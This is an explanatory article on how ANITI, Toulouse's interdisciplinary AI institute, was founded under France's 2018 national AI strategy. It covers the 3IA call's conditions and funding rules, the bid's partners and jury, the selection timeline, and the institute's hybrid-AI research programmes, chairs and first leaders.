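# The founding of ANITI, Toulouse's artificial intelligence institute, under France's 2018 national AI strategy

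## What the French state asked a 3IA institute to be

ANITI, the Artificial and Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute, is a French centre for research, teaching and innovation in artificial intelligence (AI). It opened in September 2019, five months after an international jury picked it as one of four "3IA" institutes. Its directors wrote in *Bulletin No 113* (2021), the journal of the French AI association (AfIA), that it aims to make AI dependable enough for uses such as transport, where people's safety is at stake. The 3IA label, short for *Institut interdisciplinaire d'intelligence artificielle*, came with state money and a long list of conditions.

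### Villani's diagnosis

The idea of the institutes came from Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, who spent six months preparing a report on AI policy for the prime minister and published it in March 2018. His team heard 450 people, and 1,600 more joined a public consultation, according to Cassard's *Sommet sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2019).

Villani argued that France had some of the world's best mathematicians and AI researchers but was losing them and making too little of their work. Some left for foreign universities, and others joined private laboratories, including those that Facebook and Google were expanding or opening in Paris. Public employers could not match the pay. A new public researcher, after eight years of higher education, earned about 1.7 times the minimum wage. Those who stayed spent much of their time applying for grants, and only about 12%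 of applications to the national funding agency succeeded in 2016 and 2017. The departures also left fewer people to teach, when master's courses were already turning good students away.

Villani also saw a problem with how France organised its research. Universities, graduate schools and several national research bodies all did AI research separately. He suspected that this fragmentation explained why French research was weakest in work that crossed disciplines or linked laboratories with companies.

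He proposed to solve this by setting up four to six institutes on university sites, where AI specialists would work beside researchers from other fields, students and company engineers. There was a precedent in Canada, where the federal government was dividing most of a C$125 million programme among Montreal, Toronto and Edmonton. The French institutes would form a network to pool teaching material and paperwork and avoid duplicating one another's subjects.

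Villani argued that the institutes would have no legitimacy unless an independent international jury supervised the choice of the handful of sites, and that even a jury might not be enough. He wanted a two-stage contest that began with a short application, because researchers already lost too much time to failed bids. The first stage could also ensure a spread of regions and subjects.

### The national strategy and who ran it

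President Emmanuel Macron adopted the plan at once. On 29 March 2018, closing a day of debates called "AI for Humanity" at the Collège de France in Paris, he announced that the state would put more than 1.5 billion euros into AI over his five-year term. Cassard reports that nearly 400 million of that was for calls for projects and contests in disruptive innovation. *Strategy on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Campus France, the agency that promotes French universities abroad, also lists 500 million euros of private funding. Macron promised to create four or five institutes, fund individual chairs to attract leading researchers, and double the capacity to train people in AI.

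Research and higher education had about 45% of the 1.5 billion euros, according to the AfIA bulletin. *Stratégie nationale de recherche en IA*, a November 2018 press pack from the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche, gives a similar figure of 665 million in state spending. The state set aside 100 million for the institutes, under 7% of Macron's 1.5 billion. The rest of the research budget included money for computing power, cooperation with Germany, joint work with companies, 40 chairs outside the institutes and doctoral grants.

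Inria, the national institute for research in computer science, coordinated the whole research programme. Villani had recommended giving this job to a research institute with a mission of technology transfer, but had not named one. Inria was to advise on the science, run the network of institutes once they existed, and report each year to a committee of ministers, but it did not choose the sites.

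The Agence nationale de la recherche (ANR), the French research funding agency, ran the competition. It received the bids, checked that they were admissible and organised the jury's work. Half of the 100 million euros came from PIA3, the third round of a state investment programme called the *Programme d'investissements d'avenir*, and half from ordinary state funds, chiefly the research ministry's budget. The ANR has managed the research side of these investment programmes since 2010, as its officials told deputies at a hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 62* (2021).

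The jury ranked the bids, a steering committee of state representatives drew up a proposal from the jury's report, and the prime minister made the selection.

### The conditions

The research minister, Frédérique Vidal, and the state's secretary-general for investment, Guillaume Boudy, opened the competition on 25 July 2018 with a press release, ANR's *Appel à manifestations d'intérêt pour la constitution d'Instituts interdisciplinaires d'intelligence artificielle* (2018). The competition began with a call for expressions of interest, the short first stage that Villani had wanted. The call itself, ANR's *Instituts interdisciplinaires d'intelligence artificielle* (2018), gave bidders until 28 September, over the French summer holidays, to file ten pages in English with letters from their partners. ANR's clarifications, *Précisions sur l'appel à manifestations d'intérêt 3IA* (2018), set 12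 October as the deadline for the partners' letters of commitment and settled several points the call had left open.

The state expected to give the label to four or five institutes, each with 100 to 200 people. An institute had to be strong in three layers of research: the core of AI (learning algorithms, optimisation, symbolic reasoning), its integration into fields such as robotics, vision and language processing, and its applications. A significant part of the work had to be interdisciplinary and involve the humanities and social sciences.

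Every institute had to commit to working on applications in at least one priority sector. The choices were health, transport, defence and security, the environment and the reform of public administration, with mechanical engineering and "industry 4.0" as a Franco-German theme. The clarifications made this list exhaustive. It did not name aerospace, Toulouse's best-known industry, so a bid from the city had to include aircraft under transport, defence or manufacturing.

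Each institute's research was to centre on chairs, which were funded positions for lead researchers, full-time or part-time, with money for doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and equipment. The institute proposed candidates and the international jury had to approve them, which let the state check quality after the sites had been selected. The ANR added that the jury would consider candidates every six months, that candidates could be local and junior provided they were excellent, and that a chair need not be in core AI. An institute could also spend up to 25% of its budget on projects by teams without a chair.

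Each institute had to bring its teams together on one campus by a stated date, and the ANR specified that a 3IA was not an institute "without walls". The network was to link institutes, not sites within one, and a bid from several cities was inadmissible. Within a single city, the clarifications allowed teams working on applications to stay at a hospital, a defence research centre or an industrial hall if the bid justified it. Each institute still needed one building that embodied it and would in time house the chairs' research.

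Only a public university, school or research body could coordinate an institute and receive the grant. Companies could be partners but got none of the state's money. Researchers remained employed by their home institutions and gave the institute half or all of their working time. To spare companies the usual delays, each institute had to appoint a single agent for contracts and intellectual property and have model agreements ready before it opened.

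The state wanted a teaching plan that would at least double the number of students trained, from the first years of university to the doctorate, as well as courses for working professionals. Chair-holders had to teach. Yet the ANR ruled that the state's grant could not fund courses, which only the public institutions and, for continuing education, companies could pay for. Frédéric Precioso, a professor and the agency's scientific head for AI, told the deputies in 2021 that a doubling would be hard to reach without new teaching posts.

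The remaining conditions were looser. Each institute needed a start-up programme, or a working link to one, and had to choose its own ambitious numerical target for new companies. It also had to show existing links with world-leading institutes in Europe and beyond, and explain AI to local businesses and the public.

### Who had to pay

The state programme would supply at most one third of each institute's budget, for an initial four years. Public partners had to contribute at least another third, and companies at least the last. Competitive grants from the ANR's ordinary calls or the European Union did not count toward any of these shares. The call gives an indicative budget of 10 to 20 million euros a year, which is consistent with the national funding of 100 million euros over four years. Split among five institutes and tripled by the partners' contributions, that funding comes to 15 million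 euros a year each, or nearly 19 million if split among four.

The ANR asked for firm pledges from companies worth 20% of the budget when a site applied for the label, with 33% as a realistic target after three years. In an institute with a budget of 15 million euros a year, companies would contribute 3 million at 20% and the state at most 5 million, leaving at least 7 million, nearly half, to the universities and research bodies.

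The public partners could contribute cash, lend equipment or assign staff to projects, so their share might consist largely of salaries they were already paying. Companies could give cash or in-kind contributions that related directly to the project and whose value an auditor could trace. The state's money came partly as co-funding for the chairs and partly as a capped top-up on what companies had actually contributed. If companies gave less than expected, the institute could therefore lose state money as well.

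The division into thirds also makes public funding look smaller than it was. The ministry's November 2018 press pack put funding for the whole network at 300 million euros and counted 200 million of that as state money, which makes sense only if the 200 million includes the third provided by universities and research bodies.

Two of the clarifications were directly relevant to Toulouse. The first concerned technological research institutes (IRTs), which industry and public laboratories share. Toulouse has one, IRT Saint Exupéry, which works mainly on aerospace. An IRT could join a 3IA, receive funding and host a chair, but a company's contribution could not count towards both. To contribute to the 3IA, a firm already paying into the IRT had to find new money or move some of its IRT contribution.

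The second concerned money from regions and cities, which bidders could mention for information but which did not count towards any of the thirds. This exclusion may not have lasted. When Precioso described the rule to deputies in April 2021, he said the public third came from public institutions "and possibly" local authorities. He also said that the state had relaxed some requirements during the pandemic, including the 33% from industry, because some companies could no longer keep their promises. He did not say whether the treatment of local money was one of the changes.

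### From the proposal to the call

The state kept much of Villani's scheme unchanged, including the two-stage contest before an international jury, the use of existing public institutions as hosts, full-time and part-time chairs with a duty to teach, a place for the social sciences, and ready-made contracts for companies. It made more changes to the figures and terms.

| | Villani report, March 2018 | Call, July 2018 |
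|---|---|---|
| Institutes | Four to six | Four or five |
| Length of funding | At least seven years, renewable | Four years at first |
| Money | Substantial basic public funding, plus private money that the state would match | State pays at most one third |
| Training | Triple the number of people trained in France within three years | At least double the number of students in each institute |
| Application fields | Each institute chooses from its local strengths | At least one from a closed list |
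| Chair-holders' pay | Large supplements | Each institute decides |

Villani had wanted the state to guarantee an institute's running costs before any company paid, with membership fees that small firms could afford. Under the call, a site without large industrial backers could hardly compete, which favoured places with big employers nearby. Macron set the lower training target, a doubling, which soon displaced the original. By 2021 Precioso was attributing the doubling to Villani.

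The closed list of sectors grew out of another chapter of the report, where Villani named health, the environment, transport and defence as priorities for industrial policy. But he had left the institutes free to work with law, physics or the arts. The state added two sectors to his industrial priorities and made the resulting list a condition for research institutes.

The call left out the "free zone" that Villani had proposed. He had imagined institutes exempt from much of French administrative practice, able to buy equipment first and justify it afterwards, to hire quickly, and to help foreign recruits with housing, residence permits and schools. A national office would have handled much of the administration for all of them. The call set rules for quick contracts with companies but nothing comparable for researchers, who remained employees of their old institutions under the old rules.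 It dealt more fully with one problem Villani had described, the distance between laboratories and industry, than with the other, the pay and paperwork that were driving researchers away.

The shorter term also left the institutes' future undecided from the start. According to ANR's *IA Cluster*, the state published the successor scheme on 15 June 2023, almost five years after the 3IA call, and reserved the first round for the four existing institutes, which had to compete again.

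## How Toulouse assembled its bid and won selection

### The partners

AI researchers in Toulouse worked for several universities and engineering schools, and for the local branches of national research bodies. To coordinate the bid, they chose the Université Fédérale Toulouse Midi-Pyrénées, an umbrella body for 23 higher education institutions, 7 research organisations and the university hospital, according to a press pack from IRT Saint Exupéry (2020).

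The overlap between these employers probably explains the choice. IRIT, the city's main computer science laboratory, belongs jointly to three universities, a group of engineering schools called Toulouse INP, and the CNRS, France's national research centre. None of them could easily have spoken for it alone. Explaining his support for the project, the Université Fédérale's president, Philippe Raimbault, said his organisation had wanted from the start for the institute to move research results quickly into Toulouse's industry. He also cited the range of local expertise, which ran from mathematics and computing to economics, law and ethics.

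By February 2019, more than 200 researchers from 33 laboratories and about 30 companies supported the bid, according to Université Fédérale Toulouse Midi-Pyrénées' press release *Séduits par le projet Aniti, les industriels s'engagent* (2019). Toulouse INP's *3AI Aniti project partner* lists the partners' six intended fields of application: autonomy, collaboration between people and machines, predictive maintenance in transport, preventive medicine, smart agriculture, and forecasting for the environment and climate.

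The CNRS contributed mainly through laboratories like IRIT, where its own researchers work beside university staff. Nicholas Asher, who coordinated the bid, came from IRIT. The CNRS also brought in LAAS, whose robotics platforms later made it one of ANITI's three sites, and the Institut de mathématiques de Toulouse, where Jean-Michel Loubes works on the fairness and robustness of learning algorithms. The CNRS (2019) describes its main contributions to the 3IA institutes as computer science and mathematics, followed by the social sciences.

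The CNRS was a partner in all four winning bids and at least one losing bid, so its support did not set Toulouse apart. Toulouse was more unusual in having little to do with Inria. Inria hosted the Paris institute, and the scientific directors in Grenoble and Nice came from laboratories that Inria ran or shared. Inria neither ran nor shared IRIT, and the Université Fédérale did not list Inria among the about 50 partners it named in February 2019.

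The engineering schools and specialised research bodies supplied much of the bid's knowledge of aircraft and other applications. Their part is clearest in the research chairs listed in ANITI's *General Overview* (2020). Daniel Delahaye of ENAC, the civil aviation school, took a chair on air traffic management, and Frédéric Dehais of the aerospace school ISAE-SUPAERO took one on human-machine teams. Claire Pagetti of ONERA, the national aerospace research centre, works on new ways to certify critical AI systems. Thomas Schiex of INRA, the agricultural research institute, took a chair on design that combines learning with logic. The space agency CNES and the weather service Météo-France were also partners.

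The companies came from many industries besides aerospace. They included Airbus and Thales, the car maker Renault, the automotive supplier Continental, the electricity company EDF, the drug maker Pierre Fabre, the seed and pesticide company Syngenta, and IT firms such as Capgemini and IBM. The list does not reliably show who was paying. It includes employers' associations, a business cluster, the Occitanie region and the Toulouse metropolitan authority, whose money could not count towards the required thirds. It also gives no sums, although the ANR had told partners to state an amount in their letters of commitment.

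### DEEL and the demand for industrial money

The label required pledges from companies, and Toulouse had a head start because some of its largest employers were already paying for joint AI research at IRT Saint Exupéry.

In 2018 the IRT had started DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning), a five-year project worth 30 million euros, with two Québec organisations, the AI institute IVADO and the aerospace research consortium CRIAQ. The project aimed to develop machine learning to the point where manufacturers could use it aboard aircraft, spacecraft and road vehicles. The obstacle is certification. A manufacturer must show a safety authority that a system will behave reliably in all conditions of use, which is hard to do for software that has learned its behaviour from examples.

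In DEEL, academics and company engineers worked together every day. The companies brought problems and data from their own operations, which Grégory Flandin, the project's director, considered a harder test than artificial data. The teams divided the work into five "challenges": mathematical guarantees, robustness, anomalies, bias and explainability.

On 10 February 2019 the Université Fédérale Toulouse Midi-Pyrénées and the IRT signed a partnership agreement that brought DEEL's members into the ANITI bid. The Université Fédérale announced the agreement on 18 February, the day before the full project went to the ANR. It named Airbus, Airbus's defence and space division, Thales Avionics, Thales Alenia Space, Continental and Renault, and presented the agreement as proof that they were willing to commit to the institute. ANITI's research programme would reinforce DEEL's, with the aim of making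 it easier to certify AI in autonomous vehicles.

The 30 million euros covered work with the Québec partners, and companies could not count the same money twice, so the full sum did not automatically count as ANITI's industrial third. The Université Fédérale's announcement did not explain how the two institutes would share the credit. The agreement certainly gave the bid a group of large companies with a record of paying for research on its central subject.

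Both signatories later said DEEL had helped Toulouse win. Geneviève Fioraso, who chaired the IRT, said it had helped qualify ANITI for selection, and Raimbault said it had played an important role. Both were promoting the partnership at the time, and the jury's reasons are not public. The jury had also given Toulouse its top grade three months before the agreement was signed, which limits how much the agreement itself can explain. But DEEL was already running when the jury gave that grade, and may have strengthened the first dossier.

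DEEL formally moved into ANITI on 17 December 2020, twenty-two months after the first agreement. The state had also been slow, finalising its funding agreements with the four sites only in July 2020, ten months after the institutes had started work. At the 2021 Assemblée nationale hearing, Precioso blamed the scheme's novelty and the variety of partners.

DEEL joined ANITI's programme on certifiable AI, and Flandin became the programme's operational head while continuing to direct DEEL. As part of the project, about twenty specialists in certification, critical systems and AI had already written a white paper on the obstacles to certifying machine learning, and Loubes's team had released free software for making algorithms more robust. The IRT had also opened a Canadian branch inside Mila, the Montreal laboratory of the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

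According to IRT Saint Exupéry, the transfer would bring ANITI to about 200 researchers, some of them on loan from companies. The Université Fédérale had claimed more than 200 for the bid in early 2019, before the institute existed, so the two figures probably count different groups.

### The ten-page dossier

Each site had ten pages to describe its research themes, its plans for teaching and working with companies, its partners' commitments, an estimated budget and how it would run the institute. It also had to list researchers of high international standing who promised to apply for chairs, and attach their CVs and main publications from the past three years in an annex. The ANR wanted the names at the outset because the jury would use them to judge scientific quality.

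The ANR set eight criteria and published no weights for them. Four concerned the science:

- coverage of the different themes of AI
- coherence of the scientific strategy
- number of researchers of high international standing
- scientific output

The other four concerned whether the plan would work:

- soundness of the principles for carrying out the whole strategy
- realism of the forecasts for equipment, teaching and business development
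- the partners' commitments
- fit between the budget and what the partners had promised to pay

A site could earn marks for a speciality such as aircraft certification only under these general headings, so even a site with one outstanding subject had to show breadth.

The jury's ranking was formally only advice to the steering committee, which Vidal chaired. The state's investment secretariat also gave an opinion before Prime Minister Édouard Philippe made the choice.

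### The jury

The ANR's *Jury* names thirteen people, none of them from a French institution. Aude Billard, a roboticist at the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, chaired the jury. Six members worked in the United States: Stuart Russell and Michael Jordan at Berkeley, Regina Barzilay at MIT, Martial Hébert at Carnegie Mellon, Fei-Fei Li at Stanford and Google, and Kate Crawford at New York University and Microsoft. The other six were Joëlle Pineau of McGill University and Facebook, Andrew Blake of Cambridge, Elisabeth André of Augsburg, Ran Balicer of the Israeli health organisation Clalit, Hideaki Takeda of Japan's National Institute of Informatics and Hyun Seung Yang of the Korean institute KAIST.

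The jurors were among the best-known people in the field. Russell is co-author of its standard textbook, Jordan is a leading theorist of machine learning, and Crawford studies the technology's social and political effects. The jury was independent of French institutions, as Villani had demanded, but not of the technology companies, since Facebook and Google, whose recruiting in France had worried him, each had someone on it.

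No juror came from an aerospace institution. The panel was well placed to judge Toulouse's computer science and mathematics, but it had more reason to rely on the companies' commitments when judging what aircraft makers needed.

### From shortlist to label

The competition ran close to the schedule in the call at first, then departed from it.

| Step | Date planned in the call | Actual date |
|---|---|---|
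| Short dossier due | 28 September 2018 | 28 September 2018 |
| Shortlist | End of October 2018 | 6 November 2018 |
| Full project | 3 December 2018 or 30 April 2019 | 19 February 2019 |
| Jury hearing | None given | 11 April 2019 |
| Result | None given | 24 April 2019 |

Four sites reached the shortlist. ANR's *Liste des projets proposés pour la seconde phase* gives an A+ to ANITI and the Paris bid, PRAIRIE, and an A to MIAI in Grenoble and 3IA Côte d'Azur in Nice. The one-page list includes no comments or key to the grades, so it doesn't show what the jury liked about the Toulouse bid.

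The partners then had fifteen weeks to write the full project. It needed a scientific programme and a roadmap, with the main fields of application, the staff and buildings on offer, and indicators with target values. They also had to propose their first chairs. Bertrand Pailhès, who coordinated the AI strategy across the ministries, told members of parliament that the jury assessed the content of the chairs as well as the projects, considering both the proposed research and the person proposing it (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d'intelligence artificielle*, 2019). The lists became final only after discussions between the jury, the sites, the ANR, Inria and the research ministry.

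The jury heard the Toulouse team on 11 April 2019 and recommended all four projects for the label. The government announced the result on 24 April in *Lancement de 4 Instituts Interdisciplinaires d'Intelligence Artificielle (3IA)* (2019). ANITI's slides from September 2020 date the decision to 26 April, but 24 April is safer because both the government's announcement and the CNRS give it. The slides may refer to a later formal step, or may be wrong.

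The second round eliminated nobody, so the winners were in effect chosen when the shortlist was drawn up in November 2018. Toulouse won its place with a ten-page bid and an annex of CVs, written over one summer. The following months still mattered for the chairs and the details of the programme, and the jury attached advice on which specialities and themes each site should favour.

The government listed transport, the environment and health as the preferred applications for Toulouse. The list did not include agriculture, which the Université Fédérale had named as a strategic sector in February. Agriculture had never been on the state's closed list of priority sectors, but it is unclear whether the jury asked Toulouse to drop it or the government treated it as part of the environment.

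The state had allowed for a fifth institute but did not create one. Boudy, speaking for the investment secretariat, defended concentrating money on a few sites. He said the jury had identified them as the most advanced and visible, with the most fully developed strategies. The same jury was to review the institutes after two years, when the state could adjust their funding.

### The losing bids

It is uncertain how many sites Toulouse beat. *Sophia Antipolis shortlisted among the four most important centers*, an article on the local news site Nice Premium, counts twelve proposals, which would mean eight were rejected. No official count has turned up to confirm this, and the article places the launch of the call at the beginning of 2018, although the state opened it in July.

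Two of the losing bids are on record. One was humAIn, from the universities of Lille and Artois with the CNRS and Inria. The day after the shortlist came out, its partners responded in Université de Lille's *Les Hauts-de-France restent mobilisés autour de l'intelligence artificielle* (2018). They called the contest extremely competitive and said that the result cast no doubt on the region's strength in AI and that they would carry on as a regional federation, with support from the region and European funds for their work with companies.

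Lille's plans resembled those of Toulouse in several ways. humAIn was to study how to make AI systems explainable and acceptable to their users, and both topics became themes at ANITI. Its partners also planned to double the number of students they trained in AI. The choice of subject therefore cannot by itself explain Toulouse's success. Toulouse's large industrial partners, which had safety problems to solve, may explain it, but this is a guess without the jury's assessments.

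The other was DATAIA, the AI centre at Paris-Saclay University, which Research Professional News reported had lost to a different Paris partnership. Pailhès said in September 2019 that AI centres at Saclay, Nancy and Sorbonne University were going ahead with their own money, though he did not say whether the last two had competed for the label. Aix-Marseille University had also expressed interest within hours of the call's publication, according to the Marseille news site Gomet', but that does not show it submitted a bid.

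The jury's report would settle much of this. The rules of the call required it to include an assessment of every dossier and the shortcomings of each one rejected. The ANR was to publish the report on its website, but no published copy has turned up. The ANR did issue an account of how selection worked for the successor scheme, IA Cluster.

In 2024 the state chose nine clusters under that scheme, including some from sites outside the 3IA network. It listed DATAIA for 20 million euros, the same amount as ANITI. Sorbonne University was to receive 35 million and the University of Lorraine, which includes Nancy, 30 million. Lille was not chosen.

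## How the research programme, chairs and leadership were set up

### Hybrid AI

Toulouse's researchers built their programme around what they called hybrid AI, which combines machine learning with models written by people. In machine learning, a program adjusts itself until its answers fit a large set of examples. A written model may consist of logical rules or of equations, such as those for airflow over a wing. Machine learning works well on photographs, speech and other messy data, but it is hard to find out why a learned system gave an answer or to prove that it will not fail. A written model is easier to check but leaves out whatever its designers did not know or could not compute.

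On the day the government announced the winners in 2019, ANITI promised in a press release, *Toulouse, nouvelle place forte de l'intelligence artificielle*, that hybrid systems would offer better guarantees of reliability and results that were easier to explain.

The project had two hybrid tracks. Hybrid Track 1 dealt with moving between learned and logical representations. A neural network stores what it has learned as long lists of numbers, which engineers cannot read as rules. Researchers on this track tried to translate the network into logical statements that a computer can check, and to make learned systems obey logical constraints.

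Hybrid Track 2 combines physical models with learned ones. Designers often have a realistic simulation of a product that is too complex to use in searching for the best design. ANITI proposed running such simulations to produce artificial data, then training a simpler model on the data and optimising that. It also wanted to build physical constraints into learning systems.

Robotics is an example of why the researchers wanted both. A planner based on a model of a robot's physics produces movements that obey those physics, but it becomes extremely laborious when the model has to be accurate, and it doesn't learn from earlier movements. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, needs no physical model but works poorly for a humanoid robot, whose state can take up to 100 numbers to describe. Nicolas Mansard, a robotics researcher at LAAS, planned to use the physical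 model to explore possible movements and have the robot learn from the results.

The project's remaining core subject was the mathematics of learning, including statistics and optimisation. Engineers train most neural networks by gradient descent, a long series of small corrections that reduce the error. According to the project document, nobody fully understood why such simple methods worked so well.

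### Why guarantees became the central aim

ANITI took up DEEL's concern with satisfying safety authorities. Its directors wrote in the AfIA bulletin that existing knowledge was not enough to guarantee the reliability and robustness their intended applications required. Jean-Michel Loubes, quoted by IRT Saint Exupéry, defined a robust system as one that is not wrong too often and that goes wrong in ways engineers can predict and control.

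The project described absolute guarantees as difficult, "if not impossible", for many learning systems considered in isolation. It proposed two ways around this, corresponding to the two hybrid tracks. Researchers could translate a learned system into logic and verify the translation, or place the learned system inside a larger one where other models would complement it.

Toulouse had good reasons to choose this problem. LAAS, IRIT, ONERA and IRT Saint Exupéry had long worked with Airbus and Thales on dependability and certification. Several local employers were also developing autonomous machines, from air taxis and cars to fleets of satellites. The certification programme was to cover everything from a single onboard function to a whole transport system. It also included maintenance, where researchers hoped to automate parts of the inspections aircraft undergo every 100 flying hours.

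The authorities had not yet decided what evidence they would accept for machine learning. According to the AfIA bulletin, DEEL's work was by 2021 contributing to discussions in WG-114, an AI working group at the aviation standards body Eurocae.

### A small example of a logical explanation

One of ANITI's methods from Hybrid Track 1 produces an explanation that is also a proof. The researchers write the trained system as a set of logical formulas, T, and describe the case it is given with another set, X. They call the system's answer π. They then look for an explanation, which is a subset Y of X that, together with T, proves π. Removing any formula from Y would break the proof.

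The following example is an illustration, not one of ANITI's own. Suppose that a car's system brakes if there is an obstacle and either the road is wet or the speed is high:

brake = obstacle AND (wet road OR high speed)

The car meets an obstacle on a wet road at low speed, and it brakes. To find the reason, remove one fact at a time:

- Without "low speed", the system still brakes, because the obstacle and the wet road are enough at any speed.
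- Without "wet road", the proof fails, because the car would not brake for an obstacle on a dry road at low speed.
- Without "obstacle", the proof also fails, because the car never brakes for an empty road.

The smallest sufficient reason is therefore "obstacle and wet road". It explains this one decision, but the system will also brake whenever both facts hold. If the speed had been high, there would have been two minimal reasons, "obstacle and wet road" and "obstacle and high speed", and either would have been a correct explanation.

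The braking rule fits on one line, whereas a large neural network may translate into an enormous number of formulas. Checking them is also hard because even basic logical reasoning is NP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast on every problem as the problems grow. By 2021 ANITI's researchers had shown that they could find explanations in polynomial time, which grows far more slowly, for several kinds of learning system. These included naive Bayes and linear classifiers, which are much simpler than modern neural networks. For complex networks, the directors still described logical guarantees as a promise of the hybrid approach.

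Another method, based on statistics, looks for the smallest change that would have produced a different answer. In the braking example, the car would not have braked if the road had been dry. The directors valued this method's flexibility and the logical method's rigour, and hoped to combine the two methods.

### From seven programmes to three

ANITI grouped its research chairs into "integrative programmes", each of which brought theorists together with people who had practical problems to solve in one broad subject. On 15 April 2019, four days after the jury heard the Toulouse team, the project had seven programmes and four fields of application: transport, the environment, health and industry. By July it had three programmes and two fields, transport and industrial robotics.

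ANITI's *IPs and Proposed Chairs*, the July version of the project, reuses much of the April text, so readers can trace what happened to each programme. The table uses the short names that the institute later gave the three remaining programmes.

| Programme in April 2019 | Where its work went by July 2019 |
|---|---|
| Fair, representative data | Acceptable AI |
| Acceptable AI | Acceptable AI |
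| Autonomous critical systems | Certifiable AI |
| AI assistants | Collaborative AI |
| Advanced robots | Collaborative AI |
| Design of systems and products | Collaborative AI |
| Sustainability | Dropped |

The certification programme hardly changed. Collaborative AI became the most varied of the three programmes, covering robots, fault diagnosis, brain-inspired vision and protein design.

The sustainability programme concentrated on water. Its researchers wanted to predict flash floods and tornadoes, track coastal erosion and rising seas, and manage rivers and soil moisture. They also hoped to inform environmental policy. Toulouse was well equipped for this work, with CNES, Météo-France and a large community of Earth scientists.

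The April bid proposed 43 chairs, including one that was vacant and one for which ANITI had not settled on a candidate. The institute expected to fund only about thirty. All 24 chairs that it eventually created were on the April list.

Nineteen proposals did not go ahead. They included all seven chairs in the sustainability programme, among them one on weather forecasts for aviation and another on reconciling farming with ecology. They also included all three medical chairs: Isabelle Berry's on medical imaging, Sandrine Andrieu's on predicting patients' health and Olivier Deguine's on robot-assisted medicine. Eight others were on subjects such as robot vision, the economics of data platforms and the mathematics of learning.

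Some work in both fields remained in other programmes. Nicolas Dobigeon kept a chair on combining different kinds of satellite data, and Rachid Alami's robotics chair covered assistants for frail people. The July text still mentions doctors and patients among the users of AI assistants, although they no longer had a chair devoted to them.

Soon after the award, ANITI reduced the number of its programmes and fields. It still announced seven programmes and four fields on 24 April, but by June its slides, *French Interdisciplinary Artificial Intelligence Institute Toulouse*, listed three programmes, two fields and 22 chairs.

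No public document explains the cut. The timing would fit a response to the jury's advice on themes, but the French government release that mentioned this advice still listed the environment and health for Toulouse, so the list did not reflect any advice to drop them. Inria's introduction to the AfIA dossier still repeated the list in July 2021.

Toulouse may instead have dropped health to avoid duplication, since the government had listed it for all four institutes, but that would not explain why it also dropped the environment, where it had unusual strengths. There is also no sign of a sudden shortage of money, because ANITI published the same budget target before and after dropping these themes.

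In May 2024 Université de Toulouse (2024) announced that ANITI would extend its work to climate prediction and the management of extreme events, two environmental topics from the abandoned programme.

### The founding chairs

The final 24 chairs were divided equally among the three programmes, with Loubes contributing to two. Companies lent engineers to the chairs, and some teams were large. In *ANITI Chair on Cognitive and Interactive Robotics*, Alami names four co-chairs who worked with him on robots that share tasks and space with people.

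ANITI had hoped that about ten of its thirty chairs would go to researchers from foreign institutions. Four of the 24 chairs did: those of César Hidalgo of MIT, Thomas Serre of Brown University, Marc Teboulle of Tel Aviv University and João Marques-Silva of the University of Lisbon. The other 20 went to researchers from the Toulouse area. Villani had wanted the institutes to draw talent to France, but at the start ANITI mostly gave better support to researchers who were already in France.

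ANITI published a short description of each chair's project. Four of them show how differently the researchers approached the question of trust.

**Claire Pagetti** of ONERA set out to find gaps in the certification standards for civil aircraft. Software that learns can behave unpredictably, and she wanted new approaches that accounted for both this behaviour and outright failure. One idea was to add services that detect faults while the system is running, so that safety does not depend entirely on proving the algorithm correct beforehand.

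**João Marques-Silva (explanation and verification).** Marques-Silva's chair was the main one working on the logical method described above. He used solvers, programs that work out whether a set of constraints can all be true at once. To verify a neural network, a researcher can use a solver to search for a slightly altered input that changes the network's answer. If the solver proves that none exists, the network is robust to all alterations of that size, including those nobody has tested. Marques-Silva later joined the CNRS and moved to Toulouse permanently.

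**Jean-Michel Loubes (fairness and robustness).** Loubes, a mathematician, worked on removing bias from either the data or the learning process. To remove it from the data, he used optimal transport, the mathematical study of the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another. It can bring the data for two groups of people closer together so that an algorithm is less likely to treat them differently. To remove bias from the learning process, he added fairness as a constraint during training.

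Loubes's work mattered to manufacturers as well as to people applying for a loan or a job. An industrial system can be biased because its training data came mostly from one set of operating conditions or because someone labelled the examples wrongly. This is why he was part of both the acceptable and the certifiable programmes.

Jean-François Bonnefon, a CNRS researcher, studied what ordinary citizens think a machine should do when every option harms someone. The classic case is the trolley problem, which asks whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. The designers of self-driving cars may face similar choices, and Bonnefon proposed to measure people's moral judgements about them.

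His chair fitted ANITI's view that people accept AI more readily when it makes decisions as humans do. According to the April project, human-like behaviour might reduce a system's speed or quality, and the researchers planned to study that trade-off. An aviation authority would still need proof of reliability, which public approval does not provide.

The "natural intelligence" in the institute's name refers to human thinking. Serre and Rufin VanRullen, a neuroscientist at the CNRS, looked to the brain for designs that would make machine vision more robust. Serre's chair reported in 2020 that an architecture modelled on the human visual system was much more robust than the best artificial ones and almost as accurate, though the researchers could not yet explain mathematically why.

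By September 2020 ANITI had also divided the work into twelve themes, such as explainability, language and embedded AI. The themes drew on problems from the chairs and cases from companies. Several chairs and companies worked on each theme, and some themes spanned more than one programme.

### The first leaders

The ANR named Nicholas Asher as the bid's coordinator in November 2018, and he became the institute's first scientific director. ANITI (2023) announced that Serge Gratton, an applied mathematician at Toulouse INP, would replace him on 1 April 2023.

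Mohamed Kaâniche was deputy scientific director and Nicolas Viallet operational director, according to the AfIA bulletin of July 2021. IRT Saint Exupéry had called Viallet general director in December 2020, which may have been a different title for the same job. It is unclear when any of the three formally took office.

Each programme had two leads. The pairs, which can be read from the order of the portraits in ANITI's *Artificial & Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute* (2020), were:

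- Leila Amgoud and Marjorie Allain-Moulet for acceptable AI
- Serge Gratton and Grégory Flandin for certifiable AI
- Nicolas Mansard and Christophe Merle for collaborative AI

Amgoud, Gratton and Mansard held chairs. The others probably represented industry, since Flandin worked at IRT Saint Exupéry and the directors wrote that companies helped to steer the programmes.

The rest of the original governance is harder to establish. According to ANITI's current description, which dates from 2026, a steering committee with equal numbers of academic and industrial representatives makes the main decisions and meets six times a year. Six outside scientists advise it on research, and a separate council supervises teaching. The managers and programme leads meet every week, and a council of all the partners meets at least once a year.

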